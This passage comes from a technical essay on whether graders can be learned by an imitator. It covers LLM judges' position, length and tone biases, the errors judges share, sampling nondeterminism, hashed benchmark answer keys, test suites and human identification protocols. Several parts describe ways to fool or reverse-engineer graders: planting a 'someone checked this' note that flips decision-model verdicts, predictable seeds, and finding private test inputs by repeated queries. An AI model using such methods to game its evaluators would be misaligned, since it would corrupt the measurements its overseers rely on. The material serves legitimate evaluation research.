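A rater's personal taste is the nearest thing to a secret key, but much of it is shared with other people, and a few conversations reveal some of the rest. The inputs also differ from those in the parity proofs. Only about four of the 32 features are active in a typical pair, and when features are rare, even a parity can have detectable correlates. Long texts seldom repeat, though, which is enough for a pseudorandom function to remain hard to learn. Raters' choices are also only partly repeatable. These results don't rule out a hard function in the part of those choices that reward models fail to predict, but they provide no positive evidence of one.

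### Questions with right answers

Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about mathematics and code, and this is the main limit of their study. They removed them because they expected correctness to dominate the choices and doubted that embeddings could detect it. Their results therefore describe preferences about tone, format, relevance and refusal. They don't show whether an imitator could predict the verdicts of someone checking a proof or a program, which may depend on a computation.

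Such verdicts could also be more consistent than judgments of taste. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports that two groups of annotators compared 209 pairs of answers on subjects that included mathematics and logical reasoning. The groups gave the same label to 70% of the pairs and picked opposite winners in 4.5%. In the remaining quarter, one group called a tie and the other chose a winner.

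## Language models used as judges

Developers now use language models for much of the grading that crowd raters used to do. The model, called a judge, receives a request, one or two answers and some instructions, and returns a verdict. Anyone who pays for access can collect thousands of verdicts on items they choose, so an imitator can get far more examples and make far more queries than with a human grader. Judges also grade mathematics and code, which Movva and colleagues left out of their study of crowd raters.

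Most research on these judges measures how often they agree with people. Low accuracy doesn't make a judge hard to predict, just as it didn't for the pathologists who rated Hodgkin's disease. For example, a program that counts words could perfectly imitate a judge that always picks the longer answer.

### Position and length

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) compares judges' agreement with people to the information that a simple program can read from the judges' activations, the numbers a network computes between the input and the verdict. The study covers 64 models with public weights. Fifty of them judged answer pairs from the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, in which the worse answer looks better. Mukherjee and Sitaram showed each judge every pair in both orders and averaged the results to cancel any bias toward the first or second answer. The verdicts matched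 the human labels 45.6% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. On an easier set of pairs, the same judges' median agreement was 89%.

The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the human labels. It was right 84.6% of the time. Length accounts for some of this accuracy, because the shorter answer is the better one in 79.9% of these pairs. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe was still right 68.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The activations therefore contained evidence about which answer was better that the verdicts did not reflect. An imitator that has access only to the verdicts can't use this evidence, and doesn't need it to reproduce the judge's mistakes.

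Together, the 45.6% and the 79.9% for shorter answers imply only that the judges picked the longer answer in somewhere between 34% and 75% of pairs, so the 45.6% doesn't show how predictable the verdicts are either.

More informative experiments changed the activations of 41 judges while the judges ran. Switching off a few attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias by 51% on others. Length bias followed a single direction in the activations, and removing that direction changed the measured bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a small bias toward shorter answers. Pushing the activations along such directions reversed about 67% of verdicts.

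These biases are simple systematic errors. If a judge favors whichever answer comes first, an imitator that includes answer order as a feature can learn this bias from a modest number of verdicts.

### Different judges, the same mistakes

A decision model is a recent kind of classifier that reads an item and returns a probability for each permitted verdict, without writing any text. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive generative judges that reason before they answer: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five received the same 5,003 pairs of an item and a grading criterion from seven benchmarks with human labels. The generative judges cost between 16 and 357 times as much as the decision models.

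On criteria with several levels, the judges agreed with one another more than with people. The table shows the average agreement among Jev and the three generative judges, measured by weighted kappa, which penalizes larger differences in level more heavily. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| Items | Judges with each other | Judges with human labels |
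|---|---|---|
| Learners' essays | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Single dialogue turns | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Assistant replies | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Answers to layperson's questions | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Topical chat replies | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Personal chat replies | 0.61 | 0.50 |

To see whether the judges shared mistakes, the researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets. The three generative judges gave 252 verdicts on these 84 cases, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the mistakes had been independent, the expected figure would have been 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. The generative judges also repeated 86.5% of the Decider's confident errors, against an expected 47.9%.

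The 96.0% covers only cases where Jev was both wrong and unusually confident, so it doesn't estimate how often Jev predicts the other judges. Across all of Jev's errors, the repeats exceeded the baseline by 19 to 34 percentage points on six sets and by 9 points on the essays. Some of these errors are debatable, since 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors in the sets with several human raters were on cases where the raters disagreed. The judges may have shared a reasonable reading of the criterion that differed from the average rater's.

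The overlap is still large compared with the judges' own consistency. Luna judged 82 cases twice and gave the same verdict both times on 71 of them (87%).

Rao and Callison-Burch say they have no incentives from TypeSafe, Perplexity or their competitors. Two US government research agencies funded the work, and the researchers used their own judging software. The models' training data are a more serious concern. Code released with the Decider uses GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same family as Luna, to label some training examples, so the Decider may already partly imitate OpenAI's models. TypeSafe hasn't disclosed how it trained Jev.

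### When the judge has to solve the problem

A judge may have to solve a mathematics problem before it can tell which of two answers is right. JudgeBench tests this ability with pairs of answers to problems in mathematics, reasoning, programming and other subjects. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared 14 decision models with four generative judges on JudgeBench and ten other benchmarks. Subramanian works at Scale AI, which made none of the models tested.

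The best decision model picked the correct answer in 84.6% of JudgeBench pairs, about the same as GPT-5.6 without written reasoning (84.4%). With written reasoning, GPT-5.6 reached 93.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 94.7%.

These figures measure accuracy, but other results in the paper can be used to estimate how often a decision model and Opus agree. On a pair with one correct answer, two judges disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If their accuracies are a and b, and at least one is right on a share u of the items, they disagree on a share (u − a) + (u − b). Subramanian gives the accuracy of an ideal system that passes items from the decision model to Opus only where this helps. That accuracy should equal u.

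| Decision model | Benchmark | Its accuracy | Opus's accuracy | At least one right | Implied agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | LLMBar | 87.5% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 90% |
| Decider | LLMBar | 90.0% | 91.7% | 95.8% | 90% |
| Jev | JudgeBench | 81.5% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 78% |
| Decider | JudgeBench | 81.5% | 94.4% | 97.2% | 82% |

On LLMBar, which tests whether answers follow instructions, Jev and Opus were both wrong on 5.2% of items, about five times the rate expected if their mistakes were independent. On JudgeBench they were both wrong on 1.2%, close to the 1.0% expected by chance. The shared errors that Rao and Callison-Burch found therefore don't seem to extend to problems that Opus can solve and Jev can't. But the JudgeBench test set had only about 245 items, so they were both wrong on only three.

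Giving the decision models a reference answer removed most of the gap. GPT-5.6 solved each problem once, using written reasoning, and the decision model only had to check whether each candidate's final answer matched that solution. Eleven of the 14 models then scored between 90.3% and 93.4% on JudgeBench, which was not a statistically significant difference from the reasoning judges. Jev's accuracy rose to 91.4%, so it must have agreed with Opus on between 86% and 97% of pairs.

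GPT-5.6 solved the problems when it wrote the references, and the decision models only compared answers with them. Judging 1,000 JudgeBench pairs with references and Kev-4B, a small decision model, cost $4.47, nearly all of it for the references. Having GPT-5.6 judge the pairs directly with reasoning cost $6.76. The saving is much larger when many answers share a problem. With 16 candidates per problem, one reference and 16 calls to Jev cost about half a cent, compared with 8.3 cents for GPT-5.6.

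A reference is less useful when a task has no single checkable answer. On a test of precise instructions with four candidate answers, where guessing would be right 25% of the time, Kev-4B picked the right answer 28% of the time with a reference and 50% with a checklist.

In a separate comparison, Qwen3.5-4B, a generative model with four billion parameters, scored 65.6% on JudgeBench when it gave only a verdict and 84.0% when it could first write up to 4,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning. The reasoning must have changed at least 18% of the verdicts. Kev-4B, a decision model built on the same base, scored 68.3% with a checklist. Qwen3.5-4B with reasoning took a median of 117 seconds per verdict on a laptop, compared with 0.7 seconds for Kev-4B.

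An imitator that answers in one pass may therefore fail to predict the verdicts of a judge that reasons first, even with many past verdicts to learn from. But unlike the clerk who deciphers RSA messages, the judge has no private information about the correct answer, so another model that can solve the problem can predict the verdict. If the judge publishes its reasoning, an imitator may also be able to learn from the intermediate steps.

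### Training an imitator on a classifier's verdicts

The decision models in these comparisons were general products, not built to imitate a particular judge. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to reproduce another model's verdicts, but the imitated models were text classifiers, which are easier to imitate than a judge of open-ended answers. Each classifier was a version of Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned for one task such as detecting spam, toxic comments or sarcasm.

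The method translates a classifier's activations into words. For a comment that called a film "soooo bad", the words included "bad", "worse" and "amazing", although only the first appears in the comment. Each word becomes a yes-or-no variable, and a weighted sum of the variables predicts the classifier's verdict. Across six tasks with two possible verdicts, one variable reproduced 76.7% of the classifier's verdicts on new texts and 16 variables reproduced 88.8%, compared with about 54% for always giving the more common verdict.

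On five of the tasks, a rule based on 32 words from the text matched 74.6% of the verdicts, while 16 variables from the activations matched 91.6%. So these classifiers had simple correlates, but many were features of meaning that a word count would miss.

An outside imitator can't see the activations, so the researchers trained a model with 33 million parameters, about one twenty-fourth the size of the original, to predict the 16 variables from the text. They then applied the same weighted sum. When the training also used the classifier's verdict probabilities, this imitator matched 93.3% of the verdicts. A model of the same size that predicted the verdict directly matched 92.8%.

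The 16-variable rule did worse on some tasks. On sarcasm, it matched only 75.0% of verdicts, while the direct imitator matched 90.2%, so the rule's poor result came from its limited form rather than from unpredictable verdicts. On HateXplain, a three-way classification of hateful language, the rule matched 66.0%, barely more than a rule of the same size based on words in the text. The researchers didn't test the small text model on that task, so it is unclear how many more verdicts a better imitator would match.

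They also checked how often the imitators copied the classifiers' mistakes. On 281 texts that a classifier had mislabelled, the 16-variable rule gave the same wrong label 66.2% of the time. When the researchers kept the variables but refitted the weights to the correct labels, the figure fell only to 63.7%, so most of the shared mistakes did not depend on fitting the weights to the classifier's errors. But the variables still came from the classifier, so this doesn't show that an unrelated model would make the same mistakes.

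### How sensitive transformers are to small changes

There is also a theoretical reason to expect that verdicts are learnable when judges answer in one pass. Most judges are built on transformers, which tend to learn functions with low sensitivity from examples. The sensitivity of a grading rule at an item is the number of features that would each reverse the verdict if changed alone. It is always 101 for a parity of 101 features, but averages about 8 for a majority vote of 101 features under uniform inputs, because changing one feature reverses the verdict only when the vote is almost tied.

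In experiments with Boolean functions, Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers with random weights were more likely than recurrent networks to compute low-sensitivity functions, and that trained transformers also learned less sensitive functions. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin later gave a theoretical explanation. An attention layer averages information from many positions, so changing one symbol in a long input usually has a small effect. A transformer can compute a function that depends sharply on every symbol, but only with weights so finely balanced that slight changes to them destroy the function. Training is unlikely to find such weights or stay near them.

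Low average sensitivity limits how complicated a rule can be. When a rule is written as a weighted sum of parities, its average sensitivity under uniform inputs equals the average number of features per parity, with each parity counted in proportion to its squared weight. If that average is 2, parities of more than ten features account for less than a fifth of the total squared weight. The low-degree algorithm can then learn most of the rule if there are few enough features.

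This makes it unlikely that a judge acquired a very long parity from ordinary training, but it doesn't rule out a parity of ten features hidden among thousands, which has a sensitivity of only 10. The theory also covers only a single pass through the network. A transformer that writes out its reasoning can split a sensitive function into simple steps, as experiments with parity by He and colleagues showed.

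### Rewordings that reverse verdicts

Real judges can nevertheless be very sensitive to wording. Subramanian tested four generative judges on pairs from CALM, a collection of answers altered to expose judging biases. When the better answer was rewritten in an angry, fearful or sad tone, only 9% to 42% of verdicts stayed the same. Two language models both rated most of the rewritten answers as keeping their substance, and excluding the others hardly changed the results. Adding a made-up book reference or web link to the worse answer changed about 30% of verdicts.

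These changes alter many words at once and push the verdict in a consistent direction, unlike the random flips that define noise stability. A cheerful version of the worse answer left 91% to 98% of verdicts unchanged, and a longer version left 94% to 97% unchanged. If an angry tone usually makes an answer lose, tone is a simple feature that correlates with the verdict. An imitator trained only on calm answers would miss this effect, but one trained on answers that vary in tone could learn it.

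Swapping the order of two answers, a smaller change, reversed 43.1% of Qwen3.5-4B's verdicts on JudgeBench, 29.3% of Claude Haiku 5.5's and 9.7% of GPT-5.6's when the models wrote no reasoning. With reasoning, it reversed 1.4% of GPT-5.6's verdicts and 2.6% of Opus's. Written reasoning makes it possible to compute more sensitive functions, but here the verdicts given with reasoning depended less on answer order, which is irrelevant to which answer is better.

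Imitators may also fail on items written to mislead a judge. Subramanian added a note to the wrong answer claiming that someone had checked it and found it correct. The note reversed at most 2.3% of correct verdicts for the four main generative judges, but between 16.7% and 49.0% for nine of the 14 decision models. A decision model can therefore match an expensive judge on ordinary answers but disagree with it on answers written to fool the grader. Long inputs also caused problems. On a benchmark with texts of up to about 64,000 tokens, Jev and the Decider were each right 70.8% of the time, compared with 81.3% for GPT-5.6 without reasoning.

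### Whether a judge's weights act as a key

A commercial judge's weights resemble a cryptographic key in that they are secret and have far too many possible settings to search. But two pseudorandom functions with different keys agree on only about half of all items, as chance would predict. Judges from different companies agree well above chance despite having different weights, even on many of their mistakes. The models must therefore share much of what decides their verdicts, probably because they learned from similar text and human feedback. An imitator can get this shared part by starting from another language model, without knowing the judge's weights.

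A hard function could still affect the verdicts on which judges disagree. As with crowd raters, the inputs don't rule this out. Noise doesn't rule it out either, because a judge's verdicts are mostly repeatable. The disagreements may also come from ordinary differences in bias or problem-solving ability, which a trained imitator could learn or a stronger model could reproduce.

None of these four studies trained an imitator on the verdicts of a general-purpose judge and tested it on new answers. A researcher could run this test by collecting verdicts, training imitators on increasingly large samples of them, and running the judge twice on the test items to measure how much its verdicts vary. At the prices that Rao and Callison-Burch report, 100,000 verdicts from GPT-5.6 Luna would cost about $37.

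## Graders that contain hard computations by accident

Some graders contain cryptographic or other hard computations that nobody put there to prevent imitation. A language-model judge may pick its verdict with a pseudorandom number generator, and a benchmark may store its correct answers as hashes. A test suite runs code whose behavior can be hard to predict, and an item may contain a number that nobody knows how to factor. These computations can make individual verdicts hard to predict, but an imitator can usually run them itself or do without them.

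### Verdicts drawn at random

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a program called a sampler picks one. Suppose a judge may answer only "pass" or "fail" and gives an essay an 80% chance of passing. An imitator's best prediction is "pass", which matches a single verdict 80% of the time. But it can estimate the probability as precisely as it likes by averaging independent runs. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 0.04, for 100 runs and 0.004 for 10,000. Kearns and Schapire, in *Efficient Distribution-Free Learning of Probabilistic Concepts*, studied rules like this, which can give the same input either label.

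As with the tired teacher's checklist, the randomness doesn't hide the judge's standards or its systematic errors, because both affect the probabilities.

A deterministic program generates the sampler's noise from a number called the seed. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* that the prompt and a fixed set of noise values determine a model's whole output. A judge with a fixed seed might therefore be a pseudorandom function with the seed as its key, depending on how the developer uses the seed.

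Suppose the developer resets the same seed before every item. PyTorch, a software library that many language models run on, by default uses a sampler that adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the largest total. A judge that gives "pass" a probability p then passes the item when

ln(p/(1 − p)) > g_fail − g_pass,

where g_fail and g_pass are the two random numbers. With the same seed, the right-hand side is the same for every item. If it is 0.5, the judge passes every item with p above 0.62 and fails the rest. This is a threshold rule, and its verdicts are easier to predict than freshly sampled ones. *Waste Not, Want Not* (2025) uses the effect on purpose, reusing one set of noise values to make a model's responses more consistent with each other.

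A judge that reasons before giving its verdict is less regular, because a small change to the essay can change the reasoning and then the verdict. But the proofs for pseudorandom functions don't cover this case. Anyone who can run the judge with other seeds can also still estimate p.

If the developer sets the seed once and then grades a queue of essays, the noise depends on an essay's place in the queue, not on its content. Common generators are also easy to predict. The Mersenne Twister computes each output bit as a parity of some of its 19,937 internal bits, so Gaussian elimination can recover its state from about 20,000 output bits. The seed may also be public. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, uses a seed of 0 unless the user changes it, according to its documentation page *Reproducibility*.

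To get a real pseudorandom function, the developer would have to compute the noise from a secret key and the essay, perhaps so that resubmitting an essay always gives the same verdict. By the reduction for pseudorandom functions, no efficient imitator could then predict the noise on a new essay, so an imitator's accuracy on essays with an 80% chance of passing would still be 80%. The imitator could no longer estimate that probability by rerunning the judge on one essay, but it could average the verdicts on similar essays. With 100 essays that have the same probability, the standard error is again 0.04.

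Such a judge would mislead a retest study because its noise is the same on both readings. The noise would look like the repeatable structure that the admissions officer's formula missed. Grading the same essays with a different key would show that it is noise.

### Variation between runs

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Developers can avoid sampling by setting it to 0, which makes the model always pick the most likely token, but verdicts still vary. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites retest studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% at temperature 1.

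In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority, so an imitator that always gave the majority verdict would have been right about 86% of the time. The noise was concentrated in a few pairs. The median pair had 4% minority verdicts for one judge and 6% for the other, but for each judge eight of the 29 pairs exceeded 20%. Yagubyan also randomized the order of the answers, and GPT-4o-mini tended to favor the first one, so an imitator given the order could have predicted some of its minority verdicts.

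Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs at temperature 0. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of verdicts, and two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 4.9%. An imitator that always predicts a judge's likeliest verdict has an error rate, from this noise alone, between half the disagreement rate and the full rate, so it would be wrong on about 2.5% to 5% of Gemini's verdicts. All of Gemini's disagreements came from roughly one item in eight, where two runs differed about 40% of the time. The disagreements largely averaged out over the benchmark, and no chatbot that Gemini compared with a fixed opponent went from winning overall to losing. The true rates may be higher, because the cloud service may sometimes have returned a stored answer instead of running the judge again.

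Ayyagari did not isolate the cause. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most such variation to the way servers group requests. Computers round when they add numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, a computer evaluates (10^20 + 0.1) − 10^20 as 0, but (10^20 − 10^20) + 0.1 as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions.

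In one test, a Qwen3 model answered the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the researchers made the order of addition independent of the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this fix increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

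On an ordinary server, then, a verdict depends on both the item and the server's load. An imitator has no access to the load, so the load's effect on verdicts is noise to it, much as a teacher's reaction to handwriting would be noise to an imitator that had only the typed text.

This noise hardly affects a judge's systematic errors. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared essay scores from 11 judges at temperatures 0 and 0.7. The higher temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated runs but changed each judge's average severity by no more than 9 points out of 1,000. An imitator can therefore learn how harshly a judge marks even if it can't predict the exact score on one run.

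### Hashed answer keys

A hash function turns any text into a short string that is easy to compute but, in practice, impossible to reverse. Websites use hashes to check passwords without storing them. *Hashmarks* (2023) applies the idea to benchmarks on subjects such as bioterrorism, where publishing the correct answers could be dangerous:

1. Experts write questions with short, unambiguous answers and hash each answer together with its question.
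2. An auditor sends the questions to the other experts, who answer them and hash their answers in the same way.
3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered or on which their hashes differ.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with the hashed answers.

A developer who wants to test a model hashes the model's answer and checks whether it matches the published hash.

For a given question, this grader is a point function, which outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on every other. If nearly all submitted answers are wrong, then "wrong" is nearly always the right prediction, though it has no advantage over guessing in Kearns and Valiant's sense. If some answers are correct, the function is easy to learn, because the imitator can remember the first answer that passes and predict "wrong" for everything else. When 5% of answers are correct, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance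 of containing at least one correct answer, and from then on the imitator makes no mistakes. Someone who already knows the answer needs no sample, and neither they nor the imitator has to reverse the hash.

Anyone can use the published hash to run the grader, so it isn't a secret key. It does hide the correct answer, but how well depends on how many answers are plausible. For a yes-or-no question, two guesses are enough. *Hashmarks* suggests a deliberately slow hash that takes about a minute on one core of a consumer processor. Trying 100,000 chemical names would take one core 69 days, but 1,000 cores would finish in under two hours. A language model could shorten the search further by ranking the most likely names first.

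Past verdicts on one question don't help predict the verdicts on the next, just as verdicts on one supplier on the purchasing officer's list didn't help with another. The imitator lacks information, and would lack it equally if the answer key were locked in a drawer instead of hashed. The hash does prevent partial credit, because nearly identical answers have unrelated hashes. A model learning from the verdicts therefore gets no signal when it is close, as with a long parity. For the same reason, the grader rejects "ascorbic acid" if the experts hashed "vitamin C", but an imitator that knows the experts' naming conventions can predict this mistake.

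*Double Blind Evals* (2026) proposes running the benchmark and the model together on secure hardware that releases only aggregate scores. An outsider trying to imitate the grader would then have no individual verdicts to learn from, even if the grader were simple.

### Test suites and proof checkers

A test suite passes a program if the program behaves as expected on every test. Predicting the verdict by reading the code can be difficult. Ugare and Chandra (2026) note in *Agentic Code Reasoning* that no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they always behave alike. But a test suite checks a limited number of inputs and can stop any program that runs too long, so computing its verdict takes a limited amount of work.

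Ugare and Chandra measured how well language models predict test results without running the tests. They used 200 patches (proposed changes to existing software), half of them correct, and gave the models a correct patch for comparison. Judging each patch by how similar its text was to the correct patch gave 73% accuracy, although the researchers chose the similarity cutoff that worked best on these same 200 patches. A single call to Claude Opus 4.5 reached 86%. When the model could also read the tests, explore the code and fill in a structured argument about each test, it reached 93%, taking 38 steps on average.

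The remaining errors came mostly from code the model failed to trace, library functions whose source it couldn't see, and differences it noticed but dismissed. In another example, a patch called a function named "format", which normally turns a number into text. But the same file defined its own "format" function that expects a date, so the patch crashed.

*R2E-Gym* (2025) describes a more direct imitator, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on correct and incorrect patches to estimate the probability that a new patch is correct. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that such methods cost less than running tests but can be less reliable, and that their scores sometimes depend on a patch's style instead of its function.

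If the tests are public, an imitator can run them and match every verdict. When a test takes an hour, there may be no known way to predict its verdict with much less computation, which matters to a company looking for a cheaper substitute. But a grader is impossible to learn, in the sense of the hardness results, only if an imitator with far more computation than the grader still can't predict its verdicts from past examples. The definition of efficient learning also allows the imitator that hour, so the test's length alone doesn't make the grader impossible to learn.

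Private tests resemble a secret key, since the imitator doesn't know which inputs they use, but it can find those inputs by querying the grader. Suppose each test supplies one 64-bit number, and the imitator already has a correct program. It submits a version that gives wrong outputs on half of all possible inputs. If this version fails, that half contains a tested input; otherwise the other half does. By repeatedly halving the set that contains a tested input, the imitator finds one after 64 submissions, and finding the inputs for 100 private tests takes about 6,400. Even without queries, an imitator can often predict the verdict by working out whether the program meets its published specification.

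The tests may also contain arbitrary requirements that the specification doesn't mention. *VerifierBench* (2026) found such requirements in checking programs written by language models. One program, for a bug in the Django web framework, restricted where in the code a fix could go. The model had tested its program only with fixes in permitted places, so it missed the problem. Another program treated an omitted optional argument as empty instead of using the documented default. Both errors are systematic and correlate with simple features. Anyone who reads the checking programs can see them, and an imitator without that code could learn the first from the verdicts by recording which files each fix changes.

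Proof checkers such as Lean are even easier to imitate. They are public programs that check whether each step of a formal proof follows from the steps before it. An imitator receives the same finished proof as the checker, so it doesn't have to find one, which may take years and is impossible for some statements.

### Hard problems inside the items

An item may be computationally hard to produce even when the grader's verdict on it is easy to predict. Suppose a student claims that 43 and 47 are the factors of 2,021. The grader multiplies them and passes the answer, and an imitator can do the same, even for numbers that nobody could factor unaided. The factors are a certificate, meaning extra information that makes a claim easy to check. A digital signature works similarly. Only the holder of a private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check it with the public key and so predict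 the verdict.

Some claims have no short certificate. A grader can quickly check that a student's exam timetable has no clashes, but checking a claim that no such timetable exists could require an enormous search if the school is large. But a grader with no special information faces the same search as the imitator. A grader that skips the search has to judge by something else, such as how convincing the explanation is, and an imitator may be able to learn to do the same.

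The imitator is at a real disadvantage only if the grader has private information about the items. A teacher can create this situation by accident when she builds an exercise from its solution. Suppose she multiplies two large primes to get N and asks whether a number y is a square modulo N, meaning that some whole number squared leaves remainder y when divided by N. With N = 77, the number 23 is a square because 10² = 100 = 77 + 23. The teacher can quickly check y against each prime separately. Without the primes, a quick calculation rules out about half of the candidates. Half of the rest are squares, and nobody knows an efficient way to tell which. An imitator that sees only N, y and the student's "yes" or "no" would have to guess on these. If students must also submit a number whose square leaves remainder y, the imitator can confirm every valid "yes" by squaring that number and dividing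 by N.

A more common example is the message authentication code, a short tag that a program computes from a file and a secret key so that it can later detect forgeries. A university's marking system might attach a tag to every uploaded essay and reject any essay whose tag is wrong. If the tags come from a pseudorandom function, an imitator without the key can't distinguish a valid tag from a random one. The university uses the key to prevent forgery, but the key also makes these rejections impossible to learn. But if few essays have bad tags, an imitator that ignores the tags loses little accuracy.

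### The cases against the five marks

| Grader | Lacks a simple correlate | Low noise stability | Secret key | Inputs suit a hardness proof | Repeatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with fresh noise | no | on borderline items | no | no relevant proof | partly |
| Judge with noise from a key and the item | only if every probability is near 1/2 | on borderline items | yes | if items rarely repeat | yes |
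| Hashed answer key | no | for correct answers | no | no relevant proof | yes |
| Test suite or proof checker | no | for correct work | only with private tests | none shown | usually |
| Claim with a certificate | no | for valid certificates | no | no, the check is public | yes |
| Tag checked with a secret key | yes | for valid tags | yes | if valid and invalid tags both occur | yes |

Noise stability is a particularly poor guide to how hard a proof checker is to imitate. A few random changes break nearly any valid proof but almost never repair an invalid one. If half of the submitted proofs are valid, random changes therefore leave about half of the verdicts the same, as they do for a long parity. But an imitator that runs the public checker predicts every verdict, both before and after the changes.

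## People trained to compute a secret function in their heads

Cryptographers have studied which functions a person can compute without paper or a device, because they want people to be able to prove their identity at a computer they don't trust. Someone who watches many logins and sees every question and answer should still be unable to answer the next question. The watcher corresponds to an imitator, and the person logging in corresponds to the grader.

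### Logging in with a noisy parity

Hopper and Blum's 2001 paper *Secure Human Identification Protocols* turned the noisy parity problem into a login procedure. The user and the computer share a secret set of bit positions. The computer sends a random string of bits, called a challenge, and the user replies with the parity of the bits in those positions. She deliberately gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability. The computer accepts her if enough of her answers are right.

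Suppose the strings have ten bits and her secret positions are 2, 5 and 9.

| Challenge | Bits at 2, 5 and 9 | Parity | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0110100110 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1001110010 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 (deliberate mistake) |
| 1100010001 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0001001100 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the mistakes, an imitator could find the positions by Gaussian elimination.

A set chosen at random from 200 positions would contain about 100 of them, too many to add up mentally, so Hopper and Blum use a small set. They also suggest replacing the bits with decimal digits, which the user adds modulo 10, keeping only the last digit of the total. Digits are harder to guess. If a login has seven challenges and allows one mistake, someone who guesses every answer gets in once in 16 attempts with bits, but only about once in 156,000 with digits.

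To test the procedure, Hopper and Blum connected it to a Coke machine in their department and gave a free drink to anyone who logged in. The secret was 15 positions out of 200, and each login had seven challenges with a mistake rate of one in seven. In one week, 54 students and staff made 195 attempts and succeeded in 155 (79%). A successful login took 166 seconds on average, or about 24 seconds per answer.

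The failures don't show how often people miscalculated. A user who never miscalculated, but deliberately answered wrongly with a probability of one in seven, independently for each answer, would still fail about a quarter of logins with bits, because two wrong answers are enough to fail. If users instead made exactly one deliberate mistake per login, a success rate of 79% would mean they got about 96% of the other answers right.

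Making exactly one mistake per login is easier for people, but it would make the bit version insecure. The imitator could add up the answers from each login to get an equation without noise, as with the teacher who errs on exactly one essay in every pair, and about 200 logins would reveal the secret. The mistakes therefore need to be independent, which is hard for people. Asghar, Pieprzyk and Wang (2010), in *A New Human Identification Protocol and Coppersmith's Baby-Step Giant-Step Algorithm*, argue that most people cannot err at a rate of one in seven without some aid. Juels and Weis, in *Authenticating Pervasive Devices with Human Protocols*, adapt the procedure for cheap radio tags and note that tags pick random values better than people do.

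The procedure also fails if the imitator can choose the challenges, because it can send the same challenge repeatedly and take the majority answer as the true parity. Hopper and Blum therefore designed another procedure without deliberate mistakes. The secret is a list of pairs of positions, and the user adds up the smaller digit from each pair, modulo 10. With 900 positions, elimination needs about 400,000 answers, one for each possible pair. But an imitator that chooses the challenges could change a single 9 to a 0 and see whether the answer changed. To prevent this, the user must also check each challenge for a pattern that only the real computer could have produced. A login with six answers then takes at least 576 additions, which Hopper and Blum concede is too much for most people.

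### Attacks on a small secret set

Hopper and Blum describe an attack that is faster than trying all of the roughly 1.5 × 10^22 ways to choose 15 positions out of 200. It treats the secret set as two smaller sets, one of seven positions and one of eight. The imitator lists every set of either size, including about 5.5 × 10^13 sets of eight, and calculates what each would contribute to the answers on a few challenges. It then sorts the list so that it can quickly find two sets whose contributions add up to the answers it saw. If the user made a deliberate mistake on one of those challenges, the imitator tries a different batch of challenges.

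Asghar and colleagues reduced this further with a method that Don Coppersmith devised for a different problem. The imitator arranges the 200 positions in a circle and places a window over half of them. As the window moves round one position at a time, the number of secret positions inside it changes by at most one. After half a turn, the window covers exactly the positions it left out at the start, so at some point it must contain seven or eight of the 15 secret positions. The imitator needs to list only sets that lie entirely inside or entirely outside the window, which reduces the number of sets from 5.5 × 10^13 to about 1.9 × 10^11, or 2^37. This count ignores the number of windows tried, but about two windows in five work, so a few attempts are usually enough.

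An ordinary computer can do this much work, so the version people used at the Coke machine is no longer secure. For a stronger version, with 19 secret positions out of 1,000, Hopper and Blum estimated that an attack would take about 2^78 steps. The newer method reduces this to about 2^68.

The small capacity of human memory also helps the imitator. While adding digits, the user remembers only a running total, which has ten possible values, so the two halves of the calculation are easy to match. Hopper and Blum extended the attack to any procedure in which a person goes through k secret positions out of n, remembers one of Q possible intermediate results, and gives one of d possible answers. The attack takes roughly

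n^(k(1 − log d/(2 log Q)))

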